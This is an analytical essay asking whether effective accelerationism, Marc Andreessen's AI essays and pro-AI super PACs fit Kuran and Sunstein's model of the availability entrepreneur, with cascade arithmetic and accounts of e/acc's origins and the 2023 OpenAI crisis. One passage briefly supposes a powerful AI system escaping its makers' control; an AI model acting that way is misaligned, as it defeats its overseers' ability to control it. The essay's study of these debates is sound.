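# Effective accelerationism, Marc Andreessen's AI essays and pro-AI political money: do they fit the model of the availability entrepreneur?

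## What an availability entrepreneur is and how to recognise one

An availability entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to set off a self-reinforcing public belief, usually about a risk, to advance an agenda. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the idea in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) to explain how public alarm over minor dangers can lead to costly laws. Their examples involved toxic waste, pesticides and air crashes.

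Since 2022 a loose group of technologists and investors has argued against alarm about artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether the idea of the availability entrepreneur also fits opponents of alarm. Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter that year, want the world to develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has written essays against fear of AI. Venture investors lobbied against a Californian AI safety bill. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, funded the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. All these people and groups argue that fear of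 AI is mistaken or does more harm than AI itself.

Whether any of them is an availability entrepreneur depends on whether they start a cascade, not on whether their beliefs are true. Someone who defends a false belief for years without starting one doesn't qualify.

### How a belief feeds on itself

The model begins with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. People who know several AIDS patients tend to overestimate how common the disease is, and people who know none tend to underestimate it. For most dangers, the examples come from the press. In 1996, about 500,000 collisions between cars and deer killed 100 people in the United States, but the news covered industrial waste far more. Kuran and Sunstein attribute people's greater fear of waste to that coverage.

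Psychologists established the heuristic by testing people one at a time. Outside the laboratory, people listen to one another, and the 1999 article describes two ways this can become self-reinforcing.

In an informational cascade, people who have little information of their own adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Suppose Ames says that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but trusts Ames, so he accepts the claim. Cotton would have dismissed it if only one person believed it, but takes it seriously because two do. By the time Douglas and Entin hear the claim, several people believe it, but there is still no more evidence than Ames had at the start. Each person acts reasonably in accepting the claim. A cascade requires people who know little and who differ in how easily they are persuaded. If they didn't differ, they would all change their minds at the same moment.

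In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief, or stay silent, to win favour or avoid censure, and their private opinions may not change at all. Saying in public something other than what one privately thinks, because of social pressure, is called preference falsification. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still call for a clean-up so that nobody can later accuse her of being weak on the environment. Praise encourages people to express one opinion, while scorn discourages them from expressing the other. Bystanders add to the scorn because criticising an unpopular person is an easy way to look virtuous.

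The two processes usually run together. Suppose that A and B say a neighbourhood is contaminated. C doubts it but agrees aloud, to avoid seeming callous. D now counts three believers and becomes sincerely afraid, though she would have stayed calm had she heard what C really thought. Each new statement also makes the danger easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely through the availability heuristic, and doubt becomes harder to find as doubters stay silent. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible the more people voice it in public.

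Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old waterway where the Hooker Chemical Company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, read frightening newspaper stories about the site and began going door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association, appeared on national television, and helped take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. People who questioned the health data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion for waste sites over five years. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

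### Who counts as an entrepreneur

Gibbs is their model of an availability entrepreneur. They define availability entrepreneurs as people "who understand the dynamics of availability cascades and seek to exploit their insights", and who try to trigger cascades likely to advance their own agendas. These entrepreneurs focus attention on specific problems, interpret events in a particular way and make certain information more salient.

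The definition is wider than the Love Canal story suggests. Availability entrepreneurs may be found anywhere, including government, the media, charities, households and business. In one of the article's first examples, advocates acting for companies publicise strikingly large punitive damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. Footnotes add that their concerns may be justified and that their motives may be any mixture of selfish and altruistic.

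An availability entrepreneur also need not be lying. Kuran and Sunstein think that many, perhaps most, more or less believe what they claim, since the availability heuristic affects them too and their friends tend to agree with them. When many people privately see a problem but none will be the first to mention it, a manipulative campaigner can break the silence, which Kuran and Sunstein regard as a vital social service.

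One passage in Kuran and Sunstein bears directly on AI because it shows that the model allows for industry campaigns that tell people to worry less. After discussing how environmental groups used the Exxon Valdez oil spill, they observe that groups facing the costs of new regulation, such as oil and shipping companies, "respond in kind" by reminding the public of the boy who cried wolf and advertising their own green credentials. Two footnotes add that the same social process can lead a society to dismiss a grave danger, possibly causing many early deaths.

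But these are asides in a long article about scares. The psychology that Kuran and Sunstein rely on also favours alarm, because people given a range of reports tend to dwell on the worst. A campaign of reassurance has to work against that tendency, and the article includes no case study of such a campaign on the scale of Love Canal. Applying the model to people who dismiss a risk is legitimate, but it has less support than applying it to people who warn of one.

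The article also compares its account with the capture theory of regulation, in which the interest group with more money and votes tends to win. Kuran and Sunstein accept that resources matter but argue that a weaker side can win if it times its campaign well and starts a cascade. A victory by a very rich sponsor is therefore poor evidence of a cascade, because the money alone might have been enough.

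### A worked example

A small calculation shows why early statements matter so much. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be serious or not. Each person has a private signal, perhaps something seen at work, that is right 70% of the time. People speak in turn, and each hears earlier speakers' conclusions but not their signals. Anyone who finds the evidence balanced follows their own signal. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) uses the same rules for shoppers judging a product of unknown quality.

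The first speaker reports her signal. If the second speaker's signal disagrees with hers, the two cancel out and he reports his own. Both statements are therefore real evidence. Suppose that both speakers dismiss the danger, and that a third person's own signal says "serious". Her signal cancels one dismissal and the other remains:

P(serious) = (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.063 / 0.210 = 0.30

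At 30%, she joins the dismissal. She would have done so with the opposite signal too, so the fourth person learns nothing from her statement. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was, so even the thousandth dismissal adds no evidence to the first two.

Suppose a danger really is serious. The first two speakers are both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise they disagree, their signals cancel, and the next pair begins afresh. The chance that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 15.5%. That is lower than the 30% error rate of a person who listens to nobody, but far higher than the error rate of a crowd that shares its private signals. In that case, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, people eventually settle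 on the right answer. If people with balanced evidence toss a coin, as they do in the version that Bikhchandani and colleagues present, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 24.7%.

A sponsor who wants the danger dismissed could arrange the first two statements. If nobody knows this, the third person reasons as before and joins in, and everyone follows her. The crowd will always dismiss the danger, whether or not it is serious, so if the danger is trivial, the crowd is right only by luck.

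Listeners who know what the sponsor did can ignore both statements. The third person is then in effect the first, and the risk of error returns to its earlier level. Poojary and Berry study a case in which listeners know what share of speakers a sponsor has planted but not which ones. Listeners then give every dismissal less weight, but they give expressions of alarm full weight because no planted speaker would express alarm. Planting very few speakers therefore hurts the sponsor's cause. Planting more helps until listeners start to require three dismissals in a row instead of two, when the sponsor's chances drop sharply. The last three rows of this table come from their formulas, with signals that are right 70% of the time.

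| Who speaks | What listeners know | Chance that the crowd wrongly dismisses a serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest speakers only | That everyone is honest | 15.5% |
| A sponsor arranges the first two statements | Nothing of the sponsor | 100% |
| A sponsor arranges the first two statements | Which statements the sponsor arranged | 15.5% |
| A trace of planted speakers at random | Their share, not their names | about 13.8% |
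| Planted speakers just under 31.4% of the total | Their share, not their names | about 36.5% |
| Planted speakers just over 31.4% of the total | Their share, not their names | about 21.5% |

A sponsor may need only one speaker if that person is eminent. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone a "fashion leader" if others believe she has slightly better information. If the first speaker is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it, the second person defers to her and so does everyone after, so the whole crowd is wrong 29% of the time. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, guarded against this by having its judges vote from most junior to most senior.

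There is some evidence that planted openings work on real people. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which confederates stood in the street staring up at nothing, and passers-by gathered to stare with them. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026), a simulation study of rating systems, cites experiments in which tiny manipulations of early ratings had large later effects. But judging a film or looking at the sky is much easier than judging AI policy. The arithmetic also assumes that speakers can say only yes or no, whereas real people express degrees of worry and give reasons. Cascades of this kind do not form where what people say closely tracks what they privately believe. The example therefore shows that two early voices can decide an outcome, but not how often they do.

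Informational cascades are also fragile. In the example, one new public report, no more reliable than a single person's signal, is enough to make the next doubter speak her mind, however many people have already joined. Exposing the sponsor has a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues, citing Kuran's earlier work, point out that beliefs are much sturdier when people uphold them by punishing dissent. A sponsor who wants a belief to last therefore has good reason to make the opposite belief embarrassing.

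Kuran and Sunstein write that if a spokesperson for chemical manufacturers says a dump is safe, most people will discount the claim, and some will suspect a cover-up and become more worried than before. That resembles the backfire in Poojary and Berry's model. They add that a lobbyist whom nobody believes may still have power, and people may repeat the claim because doing so benefits them. People who realise that much public talk is insincere also tend to discount it too little, so disclosing the source of a planted opinion weakens its influence but does not reliably cancel it.

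### Five tests

The definition and cases in the 1999 article suggest five things to look for in anyone accused of being an availability entrepreneur, though the article contains no checklist.

1. Knowledge of how cascades work. A practical feel for what catches on is enough. Kuran and Sunstein credit entrepreneurs with a working knowledge of the availability heuristic at the least, and add that they sometimes choose their tactics in the hope of starting a cascade. Explicit knowledge is stronger evidence, and Andreessen has published an essay on the model itself.
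2. An effort to make selected facts or images salient. Gibbs's coffins are a clear instance. A long report that lays out the evidence on every side would fail this test, even if its conclusion suited the person who paid for it.
3. Use of social approval or shame. This covers insulting names for opponents, badges of membership for supporters, and threats to the standing or career of anyone who speaks up. Argument alone does not count, however forceful.
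4. An agenda served. The agenda may be commercial, ideological or charitable. Almost everyone in politics passes, so a pass on this test alone shows very little.
5. Spread of the belief beyond the sponsor. People with no tie to the sponsor must take up the claim, at least partly because others have done so. A thousand paid advertisements are still one sponsor talking.

Kuran and Sunstein define availability entrepreneurs as people who attempt to trigger cascades, so someone whose attempt fails still counts. Spread is on the list because it helps show whether a cascade followed, which matters for judging how much an actor achieved. But beliefs also spread because the evidence for them is good, so spread alone cannot show that there was a cascade, or who caused it. Showing that a change in the polls came from a cascade therefore requires some further sign that people were copying one another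 or protecting their reputations.

This model differs from similar ones mainly in its emphasis on social approval and shame. A company that lobbies legislators in private, or pays for research that makes a danger look uncertain, has an agenda and may choose its facts carefully, but it can do this without pressuring ordinary people about what they say.

### The alarm of 2023 and three ways to dismiss it

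Much of the case against AI fear was a response to two public documents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no argument, only a frightening comparison and eminent signatories. Kuran and Sunstein describe entrepreneurs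 drawing this kind of association, and the five tests apply to the organisers of both documents as much as to their critics. In their 1999 article they expect such contests, and describe an "availability market" in which rival entrepreneurs compete for attention, each with a stock of telling examples.

People who rejected the alarm did so on three different grounds. Some think AI systems are overrated and will not become capable enough to threaten anyone. Others think AI is powerful but safe, because it has no desires of its own or because its makers can control it. A third group thinks regulation is worse than the risk, which a person can believe while accepting that AI carries some danger. Different evidence counts against each position. A system that does expert work is evidence against the claim that AI is weak, but not against the claim that it is safe. A powerful system that escapes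 its makers' control is evidence against both claims. Neither development would show whether a particular law would do more good than harm.

The claim about regulation has a precedent in Sunstein's own later work. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues against the rule that society should restrain an activity until someone proves it safe. He argues that every available step, including regulating and doing nothing, creates risks, so applying the rule consistently would forbid all of them. His examples include pesticides, nuclear power and genetically modified food. He also explains why people overlook the harm caution can do. They feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and they don't register a missed benefit, such as a drug that nobody develops, as a loss.

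That gives opponents of AI regulation a salience problem. One obvious solution is to describe the missing benefit as a loss, such as patients who die for want of a treatment or a country that falls behind its rival. The message then becomes an alarm about a different danger, and it can spread through the process Kuran and Sunstein describe as readily as the fear of Love Canal did. Campaigners who claim that AI is weak, or powerful but safe, have no victims to point to. They have to make other people's fear look foolish, so they depend more on ridicule and on the reputational side of the model.

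## Effective accelerationism, 2022 to 2026

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began before most of the public alarm about AI. Early in the Covid pandemic, a handful of technology workers with pseudonymous Twitter accounts started meeting late at night in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. As Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), many of them worked for large technology companies and were frustrated by their employers' lack of ambition, and they used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. One went by Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, and another by bayeslord. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

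The two described the movement's beginnings in a March 2023 Twitter Space with Andreessen and Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit. A volunteer's transcript is available as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* ("pmarca" is Andreessen's Twitter name). It is rough and probably not word for word, but The New Atlantis quotes one of the remarks in almost the same words.

According to bayeslord, the early rooms drew five to twenty people at three or four in the morning. Participants talked about the meaning of life and mocked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and had come to treat AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns. A participant called Zesty came up with the name "effective acceleration" as a joke on "effective altruism". Verdon announced e/acc on Twitter in May 2022 and later admitted that the announcement was partly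 a "shitpost", a deliberately silly post meant to provoke. Zesty had stopped posting by the time of the conversation with Andreessen.

The announcement came six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before the open letter calling for a pause, so e/acc cannot have started as a reply to either. But it grew as the argument about AI became public. Supporters added "e/acc" to their Twitter names and profiles, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. In October 2023, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* named Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints".

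### The argument from physics

The founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points published in Verdon's newsletter in July 2022. It starts with the origin of life. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter supplied with outside energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and use up that energy well, a process called dissipative adaptation. The founders conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder).

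The word "exponentially" comes from a real result. For a small system that exchanges heat with its surroundings at a fixed temperature, the physicist Gavin Crooks worked out how the probability of a sequence of events compares with the probability of the same sequence running backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat that the forward sequence releases, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the forward sequence is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For everyday amounts of heat, the ratio is so large that we never see a burnt match return to its unburnt state. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other possible futures, so it gives no reason to expect that anyone will strike the match. When England extends the idea to compare different outcomes,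 the result also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest did, so a tendency towards entropy would not by itself be a tendency towards life or intelligence.

The founders explain evolution as a special case of dissipative adaptation, since organisms that copy themselves use more energy. In their account, intelligence plays a similar role over shorter periods by spotting patterns that help an organism get resources. They describe states and companies as "meta-organisms" that compete with one another, and say a capitalist economy directs resources to those that are useful to civilisation. They therefore call capitalism itself a form of intelligence, an idea they also find in Nick Land, the British philosopher behind earlier forms of accelerationism.

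For their case against regulation they borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which they state as follows: the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. The same arithmetic works for companies. Suppose that half of an industry consists of firms growing at 2% a year and the other half of firms growing at 8%. The industry as a whole grows at 5%, and that average rises as the faster firms take a larger share:

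yearly rise in average growth = variance of growth rates = 0.03² = 0.0009

That is 0.09 percentage points a year. If the two halves grew at 4% and 6% instead, the variance would be 0.0001 and the improvement would be a ninth as fast. The founders infer that governments slow progress when they make everyone behave alike.

"Fitness" in this calculation means only the ability to grow, so a firm that grows by dumping waste in a river counts as fit. The calculation also assumes that a failed experiment removes only the firm that tried it. If one experiment can destroy the whole population, nobody remains to benefit from the variety. Verdon conceded in 2023 that more variance brings more potential for both harm and gain, but he did not discuss a harm that would end the process altogether, which is what people worried about extinction fear.

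The founders' objections to central control don't depend on physics and are more persuasive. They argue that officials see only part of what is happening, that information degrades as it passes up a hierarchy, and that officials' models of a chaotic system are crude. A corrupt person at the top can also damage everything below. Even total surveillance would not help, in their view, because society is too complex for any model that humans can understand. Verdon gave Covid as an example, though without figures. He said that China imposed one policy on the whole country, while American states tried different ones and found the best trade-off much sooner. This kind of trial and error also requires that states can survive their mistakes and that their neighbours can learn from them.

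Unpredictability is a problem for accelerationists as well. In the diyhpl.us transcript, bayeslord calls it laughable to write rules that would steer civilisation over thousands or millions of years. Yet the founders make confident predictions about the distant future, including which kinds of mind will prevail.

The last steps are moral. The founders say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" by encouraging the tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations. They say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life, and Verdon considers himself a posthumanist, someone who expects and welcomes successors to humanity. In this view, consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. The founders add that humans would never have existed if every earlier species had feared its evolutionary offshoots.

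In a comment beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader objects to inferring what people ought to do from what nature favours. The reader describes a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nitrogen cycle and still have given no reason to let her die. In the same way, a natural tendency to use more energy would not show that people should help it along. A movement to promote acceleration is unnecessary if physics guarantees it, and if people can stop it, they need a reason other than physics to let it continue.

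A defender could supply the reason separately by arguing that consciousness is valuable and the universe should contain more of it. Some effective altruists believe something similar. But that argument depends heavily on whether advanced machines would be conscious. The founders reply, without offering evidence, that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. The evolution of conscious animals hints that consciousness is useful, but engineers might reach the same abilities without it.

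Andreessen gave a simpler justification in the 2023 conversation. He said he wanted faster growth because fifty years of stagnation had deprived people of material gains and turned politics into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Unsure whether this made him a full effective accelerationist, he asked Verdon, who told him he had "nailed it", although Andreessen had not mentioned entropy or posthumans. Evidently a person could adopt the label on the basis of a fairly ordinary belief in economic growth, which made the label much easier to spread than the full doctrine.

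### Whether competition makes AI safe

The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. They object to letting fear guide development, and they expect markets to do better than regulators at keeping AI useful to people, because buyers can abandon a system that serves them badly and no single company controls all the systems when many compete. Verdon argued that no one model can be best at everything, so specialised models would multiply.

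bayeslord added an argument about misuse. If a few laboratories have systems far more capable than anything else in society, then a criminal who manages to build one gains a huge advantage over everyone without it. If models spread widely, people and institutions adapt to each new capability as it arrives, and the advantage shrinks. bayeslord called this "alpha dissipation", after the investors' term for an edge over the market.

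The danger of concentrated power is real, and people do learn to defend themselves by meeting new threats early. But markets reward companies for what customers notice and care about. A company that skips an expensive safety test saves money, while strangers may bear most of the harm if its system fails. A company that slows down alone also risks losing ground to its rivals. Wide release gives attackers new tools at the same time as defenders, and nobody can take the tools back if the release proves to be a mistake. Masad celebrated this irreversibility when someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model through file-sharing networks.

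It is also unclear whom such a market would serve. The competition that the founders describe rewards whatever captures the most resources, with no preference for humans. One defence of the accelerationist view is that extinction would be bad for business because companies need customers, but machines could trade with other machines. People who only want better medicine and higher wages have no reason to accept that result, though someone who shares Verdon's posthumanism might.

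### A weapon or a discovery

Verdon said in the 2023 conversation that e/acc "was designed as a memetic warfare weapon of positivity". A meme in this sense is an idea that spreads as people copy it. He said that talented friends of his had become depressed after reading too much about AI doom, and that he had heard of suicides. He wanted to spread an ideology that would make people hopeful and lead them to build technology faster.

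Earlier in the same conversation, bayeslord had described something closer to an accident. Many people already held these beliefs but had no name for them. The group attached a joke label and was surprised when it became popular. Its members had been too busy to write long rebuttals to their critics, so they published bare principles, which turned out to give critics less to attack.

Both accounts could be true, since Verdon was describing his aim and bayeslord was explaining why the idea caught on. Both were also explaining a success in hindsight, and it is flattering to claim either a clever plan or a large hidden following. The founders' use of pseudonyms gives some support to bayeslord's account. If engineers felt they had to hide their names to attack their employers' caution, some of their colleagues probably agreed and kept quiet. This would be preference falsification, and e/acc would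 have provided the benefit that Kuran and Sunstein credit to campaigners who break a silence.

The speakers' hopes for the future are better evidence of intent than their memories of 2022. Masad said that he had once tweeted about Replit's AI tool unexpectedly asking a user for a screenshot, and that a few magazines had turned this into a story about a machine getting out of hand. He concluded that the idea of runaway AI spreads very easily and that accelerationists needed an equally potent meme against it. bayeslord fully agreed and claimed to have been thinking about the problem a lot. The group also discussed how crowds had come to share beliefs and act on them in the summer of 2020. Verdon warned that governments could exploit the public's habit of adopting each new cause as fast as the internet spreads it. The speakers plainly had a working knowledge of cascades and wanted to start their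 own, which is most of what Kuran and Sunstein's definition of an availability entrepreneur requires.

They were also spreading a fear, despite Verdon's talk of positivity. bayeslord traced part of e/acc's origin to a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, and loosely paraphrased it as a recommendation for world government, predictive policing and surveillance of everyone on Earth. Bostrom argued only that humanity might need such powers to survive if it discovered a technology that made mass destruction easy. An impending police state is easier to picture than a conditional argument, and people who dismiss one danger can campaign against this one instead.

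Masad recalled an analogy that Andreessen had drawn between Lenin and people who write about AI safety. Andreessen replied that Lenin was a crank who spent decades writing articles that nobody read, until the German government sent him to Russia by train with a large sum of money. He warned against "scribblers" with grand theories and governments that back them. When Masad asked how to prevent such people from taking power, Andreessen suggested either moving before regulations arrived or preparing for a long war. He also recalled the bombing campaign of Ted Kaczynski, who attacked people he blamed for industrial society, and said he had not opened physical mail since. He reasoned that people who truly believed the world was ending would do anything. These comparisons make AI safety seem dangerous by association, whether or not its adherents are right about AI.

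### "Doomer", "decel" and the movement's reach

Accelerationists call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want AI slowed "decels", short for decelerationists. People in the technology industry admire those who build things, and both insults deny opponents that status. The rationalists are an online community that has worried about AI for many years. Masad asked what any of them had ever made, and bayeslord named a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Masad also suggested that decels long for a world government because their own lives lack discipline. Engineers who hear such remarks learn what others will say about them if they admit to being worried, though the remarks have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

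The word "decel" also hides large differences between the views of the people it is used for. Someone who favours nuclear power and faster drug approval, and wants safety tests only for the most powerful AI models, gets the same name as someone who wants the whole economy to shrink.

People who put "e/acc" on their profiles identify themselves as members of the movement. Readers can see how many supporters it has and which of them are famous, and people who know little about AI may take that as evidence that the movement is right. When prominent investors use the label, a start-up founder who hopes for their money has a reason to keep any doubts private. That founders actually do so is only an inference from incentives, and confirming it would take evidence that they changed what they said in public.

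The movement's opponents could be scornful too. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the accelerationists "absolutely bonkers". The campaign may also have alarmed people it was supposed to reassure. The New Atlantis reports that the musician Grimes warned the founders in another Space that they were frightening people and making them push for regulation.

Few measurements of e/acc's reach exist. Studio Dirt, an online publication, reported that Verdon had 67,100 Twitter followers just after Forbes identified him. That is a lot for a pseudonymous physicist but tiny compared with the American public, and the followers must include critics and the curious. In an informal Twitter poll, accelerationists split about evenly between left and right, though the poll covered only those who chose to answer. In March 2023 Masad still thought of e/acc as rather nerdy.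 By December, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, was warning a defence conference against it by name, saying "you can't break things when you are talking about AI". The label had clearly spread far beyond its inventors within the technology industry, and some powerful people outside the industry had noticed it, but none of this shows that the movement changed wider public opinion.

### The OpenAI crisis and the naming of Beff Jezos

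On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not give the pace of AI development as a reason. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he had his job back. Two of the directors who had removed him had links to effective altruism, and accelerationists presented the affair as an attempt by decels to wreck the leading AI company. The affair gave them a vivid example of what cautious people might do with power, and arguments on Twitter increasingly turned into demands that people choose between e/acc and "decel".

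The revolt at OpenAI is weak evidence of the movement's influence. Employees had valuable shares at stake and many were loyal to Altman, so they would have had good reason to protest even if nobody had heard of e/acc.

Two weeks after the dismissal, Forbes published Verdon's name against his wishes. The magazine relied partly on a comparison of voice recordings by a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver. It defended the disclosure as in the public interest, but even some of Verdon's fiercest critics condemned the disclosure. The day after the article appeared, Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name. He and bayeslord gave their side of the story on the Upstream podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), and by the end of the month he was a guest on Lex Fridman's much better-known show.

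The disclosure also revealed Verdon's commercial interest as the founder of Extropic, a start-up developing a new kind of computing hardware for AI. In the March conversation he had said he wanted to build hardware outside the existing supply chain, but listeners who knew him only as Beff Jezos could not have known which company stood to gain. There is no sign that his followers trusted him less once they knew, perhaps because they already admired company founders.

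The investor Joe Lonsdale, a donor to Leading the Future, also invited Verdon onto his podcast. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale calls e/acc a "cultural counterforce" to movements that sow distrust of technology. He says it gained popularity through viral memes, but he also considers it a coherent framework. He thinks dystopian science fiction has helped turn the public against technology and that e/acc is the antidote. His argument is close to the availability heuristic because it assumes that people expect the futures they can easily imagine.

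### Buterin's alternative and the years since

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a rival slogan, d/acc, in November 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised, among other things. He wanted to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of technologies that make attacks easier. A year later he presented the idea again in a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), at a one-day summit on the subject.

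In 2026 Buterin debated Verdon on *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast episode from a16z crypto, Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm. The firm's main podcast reran the debate as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*. According to a summary in the news feed of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, Buterin holds that a single company or state controlling the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as one with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Verdon holds that open competition disperses power faster than regulation can concentrate it. The news feed is a weak source, but its summary matches what Verdon said in 2023.

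Both men distrust concentrated power, and they disagree mainly about whether anyone can steer technology. Verdon's objection to planners also applies to d/acc, because somebody has to decide which technologies are defensive. An AI system that finds software flaws, for example, can help people repair the software or break into it. But governments already make rough judgements of this sort when they fund vaccines and ban nerve agents, and these may be better than no judgement at all.

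d/acc also made it easier to disagree with e/acc. A programmer could now voice serious worries about AI and still call herself an accelerationist, which took some of the sting out of "decel". But the new label had limits as a compromise. a16z crypto presented the debate as a choice between going faster and accelerating carefully, and people who want AI development to stop would not recognise themselves in either description.

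Andreessen Horowitz broadcast Buterin's criticisms twice, which counts somewhat against the idea that the firm only promotes one message. The broadcasts also kept e/acc in public view as the movement was becoming harder to find. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, some technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, mentioned effective accelerationism by name. But the movement had never had its own programme, and its supporters had little to do apart from posting. By 2026 its large London meet-ups had reportedly ended, and people who had followed it disagreed about whether it still existed.

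Verdon remains the movement's public face, still runs Extropic, and appears prominently among the optimists in the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc*. Journalists and film-makers who want someone to argue against AI safety may prefer a physicist with a cosmic theory to an engineer who has never thought much about the risk, so his prominence is a poor guide to how many people agree with him.

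## Andreessen's essays on availability cascades and on AI risk

Marc Andreessen knows the model of the availability cascade and has written about it in *Availability Cascades*, a post in his Substack newsletter. He calls it the most important idea he has come across in twenty years and quotes Kuran and Sunstein's definition of the availability entrepreneur. He adds that start-up founders are availability entrepreneurs too, because they have to put a product at the front of everyone's mind and get people to copy one another. Near the end, he describes his purpose in writing the post as "Trying to spark an availability cascade about availability cascades."

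The remark is the most direct evidence on the knowledge test, but it is weaker evidence that he meant to start a cascade about AI. It is half a joke, it concerns a theory, and he doesn't mention AI anywhere in the post. He also describes politicians, journalists, professors, campaigners and everyone who posts on social media as people trying to start cascades, so he risks little by admitting to it himself.

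The post probably dates from early 2023, because a reply to it, PicoBlog's *Marc Andreessen on Availability Cascades*, describes Kazuo Ueda as the new head of the Bank of Japan, and Ueda took office that April. Andreessen had already recommended Kuran and Sunstein's article on Twitter on 5 April 2022, as one of three main works on "the current thing", internet slang for whatever cause everyone has suddenly taken up. He therefore knew the model at least fourteen months before he published his best-known essay on AI.

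Andreessen's account of availability cascades is more cynical than Kuran and Sunstein's. He calls the subject of a cascade "more or less arbitrary", meaning whatever happened to be in front of people when the copying began. Kuran and Sunstein think the subject matters more, because campaigners choose it and some dangers are much easier to picture than others. Andreessen attributes the copying mainly to people's wish to sound clever and not be left behind. He doesn't mention people who keep quiet for fear of censure, although this kind of preference falsification is central to Kuran and Sunstein's 1999 article.

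Andreessen also leaves out Kuran and Sunstein's remedies. They recommend insulating civil servants more from sudden public demands for regulation, and building a scientific database that people could easily consult instead of relying on popular belief. Both proposals depend on trusting experts. Andreessen lists experts among the people who start cascades for money, prestige and power, and his only advice is to expect more cascades.

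Andreessen concludes that nobody can judge a topic's importance by whether it has set off a cascade, since many important topics never do and many unimportant ones do. This matters for his later essay on AI risk. If he is right, we would learn nothing about whether AI is dangerous by showing that fear of it spread by contagion.

The PicoBlog reply defines a cascade differently, as something that gets a lot of short-term attention relative to its long-term significance, so every cascade is overblown by definition. It also claims that most cascades stay inside one or two subcultures, such as AI enthusiasts in Silicon Valley. This is a useful warning against judging an essay's influence by the attention it gets among technologists.

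### The promised benefits

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on 6 June, a week after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Shin (2023) reported in Fortune, in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, that Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

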